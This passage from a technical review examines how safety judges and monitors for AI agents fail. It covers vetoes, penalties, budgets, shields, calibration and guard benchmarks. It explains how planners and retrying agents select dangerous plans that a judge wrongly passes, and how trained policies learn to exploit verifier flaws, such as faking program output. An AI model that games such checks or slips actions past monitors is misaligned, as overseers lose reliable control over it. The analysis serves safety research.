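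They also tested seven models on recorded runs, with no agent acting on the predictions. Each model predicted whether the current action or a particular later one would break a rule, up to the sixth action in the office and the third in the household. For several models, the share of risky actions they caught fell sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can hide this decline because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never warns is right 95% of the time.

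Despite the general decline, one model specialised in simulating agents' environments kept a fairly stable catch rate, and some household results recovered at later steps. The task was also harder than a shield's, because the model had to guess both what the agent would do next and whether it would be dangerous. A shield only has to determine whether the agent could still avoid harm.

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the office safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and cut completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate's risk verdict stayed the same in this test, so the gate could still block dangerous actions without a useful explanation. Reversing the verdicts raised the safety score to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. The safety score is misleading on its own because an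 agent that can do very little breaks few rules.

Another test replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This gives strong evidence about the next step, but Qwen's safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Violations still occurred later in some runs, either because the checks didn't cover them or because a safe step led towards a dangerous one.

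One household run shows how unstable a predicted risk can be. The gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and suggested switching the strip off first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the agent pour. A shield with a fixed label for that state would have produced the same decision both times.

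## How search finds the judge's mistakes

The agent with the mug got a dangerous action past the gate on its second attempt. A planner that compares many plans has another chance to do this with each one, and it keeps the plan that scores highest. Plans that score well because they skip a precaution therefore rise to the top of its ranking when the judge wrongly passes them. As a result, a judge can have a low error rate on ordinary actions and a much higher one on the actions a planner selects.

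Smith and Winkler (2006) proved a general version of this in *The optimizer's curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because the chosen option is often one whose estimate was too high.

As with the cost critics described earlier, the planner tends to choose plans whose risk the judge underestimates, and this effect grows with the number of plans it compares. Suppose several plans all have a true risk of 5%, and the judge's estimates vary independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate averages 3.3% among three plans, 1.9% among ten and about zero among 100, even though the judge is equally accurate in each case.

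*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that large errors of this kind can occur even when the underlying models are accurate, stable and well calibrated. Of 55 sampled management papers that estimated the benefits of a decision rule, 53 used a method with this flaw.

### Ten dangerous plans and a 17% miss rate

Suppose a planner has found ten dangerous plans that all pay more than any safe one. The judge misses 17% of dangerous plans, the rate Anthropic reported for auto mode. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one dangerous plan passes is

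1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 0.84.

With three dangerous plans, the probability is 43%. Whenever one passes, the planner picks it, because it pays more than the safe plans.

This problem would not show up in the judge's overall figures. If the planner also has 990 harmless plans and the judge's false alarm rate is 0.4%, an average of 986 harmless plans and 1.7 dangerous ones pass. A plan picked at random from these would be dangerous about 0.2% of the time, compared with 84% for a plan picked for its reward.

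This large difference depends on dangerous plans tending to have higher rewards. They often do, because precautions take time and effort. For example, the copying step makes Plan B less rewarding than Plan A. If a harmless plan had the highest reward, the planner would nearly always choose it, and the judge's misses would rarely matter.

An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is also searching. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

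(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the share of all answers that are correct, ε is the probability that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the share of all answers that pass. With auto mode's error rates, if 90% of an agent's proposals are safe, about 2% of those that pass are dangerous. If only 10% are safe, the figure is 61%. A pass that comes after many blocks therefore deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first attempt. On mathematics problems, the paper found that false positives made up a larger share of accepted answers when the model had needed more attempts.

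Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that extra attempts at writing a program can do more harm than good, because some wrong programs pass the tests. When they counted that harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### When the errors are shared

If all ten dangerous plans depend on the same possible blind spot, the judge passes either all of them or none, and the probability that the planner picks a dangerous plan is 17% instead of 84%. If the plans fall into three kinds, with errors shared within each kind and independent between kinds, the probability is 43%. Searching more plans of the same kind then adds no risk, but a wider search may reach more kinds.

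Shared errors are less frequent than independent ones but more persistent. If the judge made new, independent errors on each task, they would lead to a dangerous choice in about 84 of 100 similar tasks. With one possible blind spot that covers every task, there is an 83% chance that none of the 100 choices would be dangerous and a 17% chance that all of them would be. A short trial would probably reveal the independent errors, but it would reveal the blind spot only if someone checked the plans the judge had passed.

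Different judges can also share errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. These results concern correctness, not safety, but they give reason to doubt that a second or third safety judge would catch most of what the first one misses.

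### How each formulation responds to a misjudged plan

The table compares each of three misjudged plans with Plan B, which has a reward of 8 and a correctly reported risk of 0.01. Each misjudged plan has a true risk of 0.3. The last four columns give the planner's choice.

| Misjudged plan | Reward | Reported risk | Veto at 0.02 | Penalty weight of 80 | Budget of 0.02 | Lexicographic, no slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
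| E | 8.5 | 0.019 | E | B | E | B |
| F | 8.5 | 0 | F | F | F | F |
| G | 1 | 0 | B | B | B | G |

A plan that passes the veto keeps its full reward, so Plan E beats Plan B by half a point. A shield that relies on the judge's risk estimates has the same weakness, and a search can find any path left open by a state the judge missed.

The penalty takes 1.5 points off Plan E, which is enough to put it behind Plan B but only about 6% of the 24 points a correct report would have taken off. Plan F loses no points. Penalties are still not safer than the veto in general. At this weight, the planner prefers Plan A to Plan B whenever the judge reports A's risk as less than 0.035, whereas the veto blocks A at any report above 0.02.

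Plan E uses 0.019 of the 0.02 budget. This leaves almost nothing for later steps, but the planner can still choose E. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that budgets are especially sensitive to errors near the limit. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate on the wrong side of the budget moves the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction.

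In tests by Wu and colleagues, a standard learner severely underestimated costs and often exceeded its cost limit, much as Gao and colleagues found for other methods. Wu and colleagues instead trained several cost critics and added a multiple of the standard deviation of their estimates to the average, so that disagreement counts as extra risk. A designer could do the same with several judges, but this would not correct an error that all the judges share.

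A lexicographic order without slack selects the plan with the lowest reported risk, so it favours plans whose risk the judge underestimates most, whatever their reward. It correctly rejects Plan E but picks Plan G, which is 30 times as dangerous as Plan B and earns 7 points less. Iyengar's analysis of systems that submit the top-scoring answer applies here. With many candidates, the result depends much more on how reliable the scores are at the very top of the scale than on their average accuracy. A lexicographic order without slack could therefore work well if the judge's reports of zero risk are almost certainly right. A slack of 0.01 would also help in this example, because Plan B would tie with Plan G on safety and win on reward.

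### Training with random errors

Training selects in a similar way, because a policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Two studies from 2026 tested how much error this process can tolerate. Both trained language models to write Python programs and used a verifier to reward correct ones, so neither tested safety verdicts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by

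J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the first rate is the share of correct programs that it rewards and the second is the share of wrong programs that it rewards. Their analysis of GRPO, the training method described earlier, predicts that a model improves when J is positive, makes no systematic progress when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors should slow learning without changing the final accuracy.

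The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and they flipped each verdict at random, with fixed probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the training set, with five runs per setting. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
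|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning moved in the predicted direction, but the runs were too short to show whether a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. At a J of 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones, which suggests that misses may be worse than false alarms in safety training too.

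Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts. With no results reversed, the model's programs passed an average of 89.0% of the tests late in training. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. Performance dropped sharply once 40% of the groups were reversed.

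Training can tolerate these errors because it averages over many groups. If 20% of the groups push the update in the wrong direction and the rest push it in the right one, the average is still right. Errors within a group were more harmful. The best score was 86.4% when the researchers reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

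Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's ratings kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the second result is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit the judge's errors.

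### Training with errors that a policy can learn

The researchers in both studies drew new random errors each time, so the errors could not represent a blind spot. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic using a verifier that was exact except for one consistent flaw. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
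|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" flaw, the models learned to write text that looked like a program and make up its output. The "Certainly" flaw did less damage because a model can add that word to a correct solution.

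The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, making the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct value reduced its initial error rate but led to worse results. A policy can also exploit a flaw only after coming across it. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not harm it.

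Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and likewise concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They also warned that researchers usually measure error rates on a fixed set of answers, while a policy's answers change as it learns. In one study they cite, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That study did not involve training, so it is only indirect evidence that a judge gets worse as a policy improves.

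### From wrong programs to lost databases

The result about the direction of learning applies only partly to safety verdicts. A dangerous action that passes is a false positive here, so auto mode's error rates give a J of 1 − 0.17 − 0.004 = 0.826. But the programming models had no competing reward for wrong answers, whereas dangerous actions often earn more than harmless ones. If each flag subtracts P points, a dangerous action loses 0.826P more than a harmless one on average. P must therefore be above 2.4 to cancel Plan A's 2-point lead over Plan B, or above 6.7 if J is 0.3.

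Dangerous actions may also be too rare to learn from. If one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain one. Wrong programs, by contrast, are common early in training.

The tolerance for errors carries over least well. One percentage point is a minor loss in a programming score, but it is Plan B's entire risk of destroying the customer records. A wrongly rewarded program causes one misleading training update, which later updates can correct, but if an agent trains on a live database, a single mistake the judge misses can cause permanent damage. Training on disposable copies avoids this, but someone still has to measure how often the finished policy causes harm, including harm the judge doesn't flag.

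Averaging also protects training from some of the judge's mistakes, but it doesn't protect a planner that searches at run time. Reversing 20% of the groups barely affected the programming model because the other 80% outweighed them. In the example with ten dangerous plans, if the judge correctly rejects nine but passes the tenth, the planner can still choose the tenth.

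## Experiments that compare the formulations

To find out which formulation works best with a fallible judge, researchers have to test several formulations on the same task with the same judge. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, which also varied the judge.

### A near-ban and a penalty in 25 text games

The experiment used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and scores points for solving puzzles. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and graded each act that harms others on a scale from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (such as killing a person). An agent's immorality score is the sum of these grades over an episode of up to 100 actions.

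The language model GPT-2 proposed commands, and a network trained by Q-learning estimated the long-run value Q of each one. The agent then picked a command with probability proportional to exp(Q). The judge was another language model, RoBERTa-large, which the researchers had trained on everyday moral judgements. It took only the proposed command as input, phrased as a sentence beginning with "I", and scored how immoral the command was. Its AUROC on the games' actions was 0.725, and the threshold on its score gave a false alarm rate of 10%.

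Hendrycks and colleagues used the judge in three ways. The near-ban subtracted 10 from the Q-value of every flagged command. The reward penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent took a flagged action. The raw-score method had no threshold and subtracted 10 times the judge's score from the Q-value. They also ran the near-ban and the penalty with a perfect judge, which had access to the annotations.

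| Method | Judge | Immorality per episode | Share of available score earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Raw score | Fallible | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward penalty | Fallible | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Near-ban | Fallible | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Near-ban | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the fallible judge, the near-ban reduced immorality by 39% and the penalty by 31%. (The paper's text gives 64% for the near-ban, but its tables support 39%.) The near-ban scored lower than the penalty in 18 of the 25 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of its average improvement.

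The perfect judge lowered immorality by 1.77 points under the near-ban and 0.89 points under the penalty, which widened the gap between the two methods from 0.25 to 1.13 points. The penalty with a perfect judge did better than the near-ban with a fallible one, so improving the judge had a larger effect here than changing the formulation, although no real judge could improve that much.

A judge with poor overall accuracy can still be better at preventing the worst harms. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the moral judge with one trained to rate how pleasant a situation is, the AUROC fell to 0.594 and total immorality under the near-ban rose to 2.44, but immorality from grade 3 acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode.

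The near-ban hardly slowed the agents' progress, but they earned less than 4% of the available score. The expert walkthroughs earned the full score with an immorality score of 14.12, even though they contain few unnecessary immoral acts. A more capable agent would therefore reach puzzles that require some harm, and a near-ban might slow it much more there.

### Subtracting 10 or 0.5

The near-ban was also a far stronger intervention than the penalty. Because the agent chooses in proportion to exp(Q), subtracting 10 from a command's value divides its odds by about 22,000. A penalty of 0.5, once fully learned, divides them by only about 1.6, leaving aside any effect on later steps. The near-ban applies from the start, whereas the agent must take flagged actions before it can learn from the penalty.

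The judge was perfect, so its errors cannot explain the remaining immorality of 1.26 under the penalty. The small size of the penalty is an obvious candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues report no results for larger penalties, so the experiment shows only that a near-ban beat one weak penalty, not that bans beat penalties in general.

They also point out an advantage of penalties. A reward arrives after the action, so it can reflect consequences that nobody could have foreseen from the command. Their fallible judge read only the command, so it could not use this advantage. A judge that read the logs after a practice migration might detect lost records that it had not predicted.

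### Raw probabilities and thresholds

Using the judge's raw score led to more immorality and less progress than using a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise. A harmless command that the judge scored at 0.2 lost 2 points of value under the raw score, which made it about seven times less likely to be chosen, but it lost nothing under the threshold of 0.39.

In other experiments, keeping the probability worked better than rounding it. Rounding the judge Jev's probabilities weakened Lee and colleagues' chatbot training, as described earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) compared shields that used noisy sensor readings directly with shields that first rounded them to 0 or 1. Rounding reduced safety even though the sensors were more than 99% accurate.

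A plausible explanation is that intermediate scores are informative when they come from an accurate source but mostly noise when they come from a weak classifier. The training method also matters, since the chatbots learned by comparing groups of answers and the text-game agent did not.

On a general test of helpfulness, all 15 saved versions of the Llama chatbot trained on Jev's probability alone lost to the original model. When Lee and colleagues added a separate reward for helpfulness, the chatbot won 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons in two runs. A Qwen chatbot still lost to its original model.

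### Sweeping the penalty and the multiplier

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) compared their shield with penalty and budget methods, which they tried at a range of settings. Their agent crosses a simulated city to reach a goal worth 1 point. In half the episodes, pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The agent chooses among four "options", each of which takes it to the next junction in one direction. Breaking a safety rule ends the episode.

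The safety signal is exact. A written rule and noise-free sensors establish whether the next move would hit a pedestrian or enter a forbidden zone. From this signal, the shield learns to predict the probability that an option o, started in state s, will be safe all the way:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₀ × p₁ × … × p_(T−1) ],

where pₜ is the probability that move t is safe and T is the number of moves. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1.

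The table shows part of the search for good settings. Return is the discounted reward, and violations are totalled over the training run. The multiplier rows use a cost limit of zero.

| Method | Setting | Return, large map | Violations, large map | Return, small map | Violations, small map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.716 | 112 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.681 | 110 |
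| Penalty | 1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.679 | 99 |
| Multiplier | Step size 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 | 0.741 | 88 |
| Multiplier | Step size 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 | 0.731 | 95 |
| Multiplier | Step size 0.15 | 0 | 206 | 0.703 | 86 |

On the large map, the agent learned to reach the goal without a penalty, but never with any penalty. The safe route is a long detour, and even a small penalty probably discouraged the agent from exploring far enough to find it. The penalised agents had fewer violations than the successful multiplier agents, but only because they never reached the goal.

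The multiplier's step size affected the return more than the cost limit did. At a step size of 0.01, raising the limit from 0 to 0.3 changed the return only from 0.607 to 0.610. With the limit at 0, raising the step size to 0.15 reduced the return to zero, and the agent could no longer do the task.

While learning its safety predictions during training, the shield had 83% fewer violations than the tuned multiplier on the large map. On the small map, it had 80% fewer than the multiplier and 79% fewer than the tuned penalty. Its final returns roughly matched those of the methods that solved each map. A version that learned the predictions before training did even better, but it used extra data.

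These results are partial evidence against the objection that shields outperform only weak penalties. A tenfold increase in the penalty reduced violations on the small map by just 12%. But Ascari and colleagues tested no penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. Researchers who propose a shield may also have little reason to look for the best penalty. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, expected their unshielded agent, trained with penalties, to do poorly on safety.

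A language-model judge would change the comparison. The shield multiplies the probabilities for all the moves in an option, so small overestimates of risk would make it favour short options, much as false alarms under a penalty favour short plans.

This type of shield also does little about small risks. If a policy were equally likely to pick database plans A and B, multiplying their probabilities by 0.95 and 0.99 and renormalizing would still leave A with a 49% chance. The shield worked well in the city because the dangerous options there were almost certain to break a rule.

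### A shield that knows the dangers in advance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) compared an earlier shield, based on the risk allowances described above, with two budget methods: a Lagrangian learner and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the limit into each policy update. The tasks were a video-streaming problem, four grid worlds and Pac-Man, with limits of 0.1% to 5% on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

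The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than both budget methods in every task. The budget methods seemed to learn to avoid danger but struggled to earn reward at the same time.

However, the shield knew exactly which states were unsafe and how likely each action was to lead to them. The budget methods had to learn this from experience, which is very hard when the limit is strict. In the streaming task, the 25,000 training steps make 625 episodes, and the limit allowed violations in 0.1% of episodes. An agent exactly at the limit would break the rule 0.6 times on average during training, so it would have almost no evidence about whether it was complying.

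Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tried a much looser limit of 50%, with three runs per method. At that limit, CPO found the best policy in two simple tasks, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian learner still failed. Neither budget method converged within a million steps on the harder grid worlds, so the strict limits only partly explain their failures.

The experiment shows how valuable a correct model of danger is, but it can't separate that value from the shield's effect. A fairer test would give the budget methods the same information, for example by counting the shield's calculated risk for each action against their budget. With a language-model judge, the shield would lose its exact labels, and the budget methods would gain warnings before any harm occurred. Both changes would probably narrow the gap.

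### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trains with a shield may still need it afterwards. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield performed better than unshielded ones while the shield was in place. When the researchers removed it, the agents trained with the shield earned less reward and broke more safety rules than those trained without one. With a strict shield, telling the learner which actions were unsafe greatly reduced its violations.

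*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a way to use a vision-language model to teach a robot to avoid danger. The model scores each camera view against a written safety rubric, and a critic learns to predict future danger from the scores. The robot's policy learns from the task reward when the critic predicts that the situation is safe, and otherwise learns to increase safety. After training, the robot works without a shield, so if the rubric scores miss a hazard, the policy can miss it too.

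### Hard and soft versions of the same barrier

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the way an agent used its risk estimates while keeping the estimates the same. Their agent has a fixed policy and adapts to a new task by using the record of its earlier attempts. Four cost critics predict the total future cost of each candidate action, and a barrier compares the highest prediction with what is left of the budget:

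margin = remaining budget − predicted cost.

The hard version removes every candidate with a negative margin. If none is left, it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The soft version keeps all the candidates but multiplies the weight of those with a negative margin by exp(margin). An action predicted to overspend by 1 unit therefore keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to overspend by 5 units keeps less than 1%. The critics learned from exact simulator costs, so their errors come from prediction, not from inaccurate cost data.

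The two versions performed similarly in four of five tasks. In the fifth, where a simulated robot called HalfCheetah must run at a safe speed, the hard version earned more reward but also had a higher safety cost. This is surprising, because the hard version never picks an action that it predicts will exceed the cost limit if another candidate stays within it.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that inaccurate predictions moved actions across the threshold. The model's error in predicting the next state was 0.046 for HalfCheetah, about five times the next-largest error. But this error changed the predicted cost by only 0.043 in the critics' units, the smallest change among the five tasks. The barrier also doesn't use next-state predictions when it chooses actions.

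Another possible cause is the fallback rule. In HalfCheetah, about 20% of decisions had no candidate that fitted the budget, compared with less than 3% in the three other robot tasks, and sampling more candidates hardly helped. One unusual task isn't enough to separate these explanations.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the soft barrier with a penalty in a grid world. The penalty multiplied each action's weight by exp(−β × predicted cost), while the barrier applied the same strength β only to predicted cost above the budget.

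| Strength β | Return, penalty | Cost, penalty | Return, barrier | Cost, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 2.043 | 0.780 | 1.816 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 1.833 | 0.769 | 1.750 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 1.633 | 0.593 | 1.489 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 1.379 | 0.382 | 1.057 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 0.859 | 0.218 | 0.948 |

Comparing settings with similar costs is fairer than comparing settings with the same β. At a cost of about 1.8, the agent with the barrier earned 0.780 and the agent with the penalty earned 0.633. The barrier probably did better because it leaves the agent free to act while enough budget remains, whereas the penalty discourages costly actions even then. Some of the difference may come from training, since each agent had trained with its own rule at β = 1.

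A soft rule reacts gradually to a judge's errors, but it isn't always safer than a hard rule. Suppose the remaining risk budget is 0.02 and the judge correctly puts Plan A's risk at 0.05. Cutting Plan A's weight to a tenth requires a β of about 77. If the judge then underestimates every risk by half, Plan A keeps 68% of its weight under the soft rule, while the hard rule still removes it because 0.025 is still over budget. The soft rule does better when the judge wrongly puts a harmless plan just over budget, because that plan remains available.

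### The missing comparison

Only one of these side-by-side tests of formulations in planning agents, by Hendrycks and colleagues, used a language model as the judge, and that model was a small classifier from 2021. Tetteh and Fleming tested a vision-language signal in a budget method but not in a veto. Zhao and colleagues compared a gate with optional advice but not with a penalty. Skalse and colleagues compared a lexicographic order with budget methods, using costs from the environment.

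No published study appears to have compared all five formulations on the same task, using verdicts from one current language-model judge and equal tuning effort for each. Such a study would also need to add known scale errors, random errors and blind spots to the verdicts. Otherwise, one formulation might perform best only because its threshold suited that judge.

The study would have to be large to measure rare harms. Distinguishing a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would require about 2,300 runs per formulation. Testing five formulations with the original verdicts and with each of the three kinds of error would take about 46,000 runs.

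## Correcting the judge and combining the formulations

A designer who must choose a formulation before anyone runs such a large study can still reduce the damage from a fallible judge. The designer can correct the verdicts before the planner uses them, and can also combine formulations so that one limits the failures of another.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects stated probabilities by fitting a curve with two parameters to labelled cases:

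1. Collect the judge's verdicts on cases with known outcomes that played no part in building the judge.
2. Convert each stated probability s into log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)).
3. Find the values of a and b that make the known outcomes most likely under p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).
4. Replace every new verdict with p.

The parameter b shifts all the risks up or down, and a stretches or compresses the differences between them. For the hypothetical judge described earlier, harm followed verdicts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in 2%, 10% and 40% of cases. The best fit is about a = 0.8 and b = −2.2, which turns these verdicts into 0.02, 0.10 and 0.39. The order of the risks stays the same as long as a is positive.

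*NEXUS* fitted the curve to 60 plans. On 128 other plans, the expected calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.013, the 6.5-fold improvement mentioned earlier. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, reached 0.012. *NEXUS* still used Platt scaling, because a more flexible curve can easily fit the peculiarities of 60 cases.

The correction still depends on how common harm was in the labelled cases. In the NEXUS test set, 103 of the 128 plans were unsafe. In a setting where only one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, a plan the same scorer rated 0.9 would have a true risk of about 0.2%. The designer can correct this by lowering b, but to do so needs an estimate of how common harm is in the new setting.

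### Which repair suits which error

Rescaling corrects errors in the scale of the judge's ratings. If the judge rates plans A and B at 0.50 and 0.10, ten times their true risks, a curve with a = 0.75 and b = −2.94 maps the ratings back to 0.05 and 0.01. This correction helps penalties, budgets and thresholds, but a lexicographic order without slack doesn't need it.

Averaging verdicts from repeated queries reduces random error. Suppose the judge's verdicts on plans A and B vary around the true risks with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. A single pair of verdicts puts the plans in the wrong order about 8% of the time, and averages of four verdicts do so about 0.2% of the time. A designer who intends to use averages should also fit the curve to averages, because noise in single verdicts makes the fitted curve too flat.

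Neither rescaling nor averaging helps when a judge overlooks relevant information. NEXUS had this problem on AgentHarm, a benchmark that often pairs harmful and harmless requests that use the same tools. Its monitor checked the planned tool calls but not the request. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks and, judging by its reported precision, about 68% of the harmless ones.

Giving a judge new information can let it catch dangers it had missed. When NEXUS checked each turn of a session separately, it missed all 95 dangerous turns in a test of multi-step attacks, such as reading a sensitive file and later sending its contents elsewhere. After the researchers added a memory of earlier turns, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, so real attacks would probably be harder to catch.

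### Abstaining to keep errors below a limit

A judge can also withhold its least certain verdicts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use labelled cases to decide how uncertain is too uncertain. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. Its uncertainty is highest when it gives "True" and "False" equal probability. The procedure for setting the threshold is:

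1. Choose the largest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, α.
2. For each possible uncertainty threshold, count the labelled cases that fall below it and the wrong verdicts among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this upper limit at or below α.

The upper limit depends on the number of cases as well as the share of errors. Two errors in 100 accepted cases give a limit of 6.2%, and four in 200 give 4.5%. If α is 5%, only the second result is good enough. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 accepted cases, even with no errors.

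When the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and queries the judge again with the top three results. The system accepts the new verdict only if it passes a second threshold, and otherwise the judge abstains. The table shows the share of verdicts the system accepted when an eight-billion-parameter model judged answers to two sets of questions.

| Error limit α | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
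|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 2% |
| 15% | 91% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 82% |

The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in all the tests. Web search greatly increased the share of verdicts the judge could accept. Without it, at a limit of 20%, the judge could accept only 59% of verdicts on TriviaQA and 7% on Natural Questions. The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and it is weakened by picking the best of many pairs on the same labelled cases. Badshah and colleagues describe a stricter version that corrects for this.

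These limits cover both safe actions that the judge blocks and dangerous actions that it passes. A safety designer would want a separate, much lower limit for the dangerous actions, but this judge abstained almost every time at low limits. The planner also needs a rule for abstentions. Treating them as blocks raises the false alarm rate, and sending them to a person gives that person more requests to review.

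### When new cases stop resembling the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Badshah and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by repeating the web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages overlapped with the original results, but the error rate stayed below the limit. However, the test used the same questions and answers, and nobody had selected the answers for their ability to get past the judge.

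A planner makes that kind of selection. Suppose the judge accepts 300 labelled plans as safe and three are dangerous, all because they delete a backup. The upper limit on the error rate is about 2.6%, below the α of 3%. If the planner then learns that deleting backups saves time, and half of its accepted plans delete one, about half of the accepted plans are dangerous even though the judge and its threshold have not changed. A planner that searches at run time can cause the same shift without learning anything, through the selection effect described earlier.

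Badshah and colleagues recommend recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the model it assesses changes. Every update to a policy in training changes the assessed model, so the threshold needs fresh labels, as does the budget correction described earlier.

### Passing, holding and blocking

*DreamGuard* combines a veto on immediate danger with a softer response to accumulated risk. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the agent's work and produces two scores for each proposed action, one for immediate hazard and one for signs that the run is heading towards harm. If the hazard score reaches its threshold, the guard blocks the action. Otherwise it calculates a combined score,

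S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃),

where p₁ is the immediate hazard, p₂ and p₃ are two averages of the accumulated risk, and the w's are weights. If S reaches a second threshold, the guard holds the action. With weights of 1, scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.61, so three weak signals can stop an action that none of them would stop alone.

The researchers set both thresholds using safe runs only. To allow false alarms on about 5% of runs, for example, they would take the highest score from each of 99 safe runs and use the 95th-lowest as the threshold. This limits false alarms but not misses. The researchers then applied the network and thresholds from one benchmark, SafetyDrift, unchanged to three others.

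| Benchmark | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The false alarm rate was eight times higher on AgentDojo than on SafetyDrift, although no planner had adapted to the guard. New kinds of task alone made the calibration unreliable.

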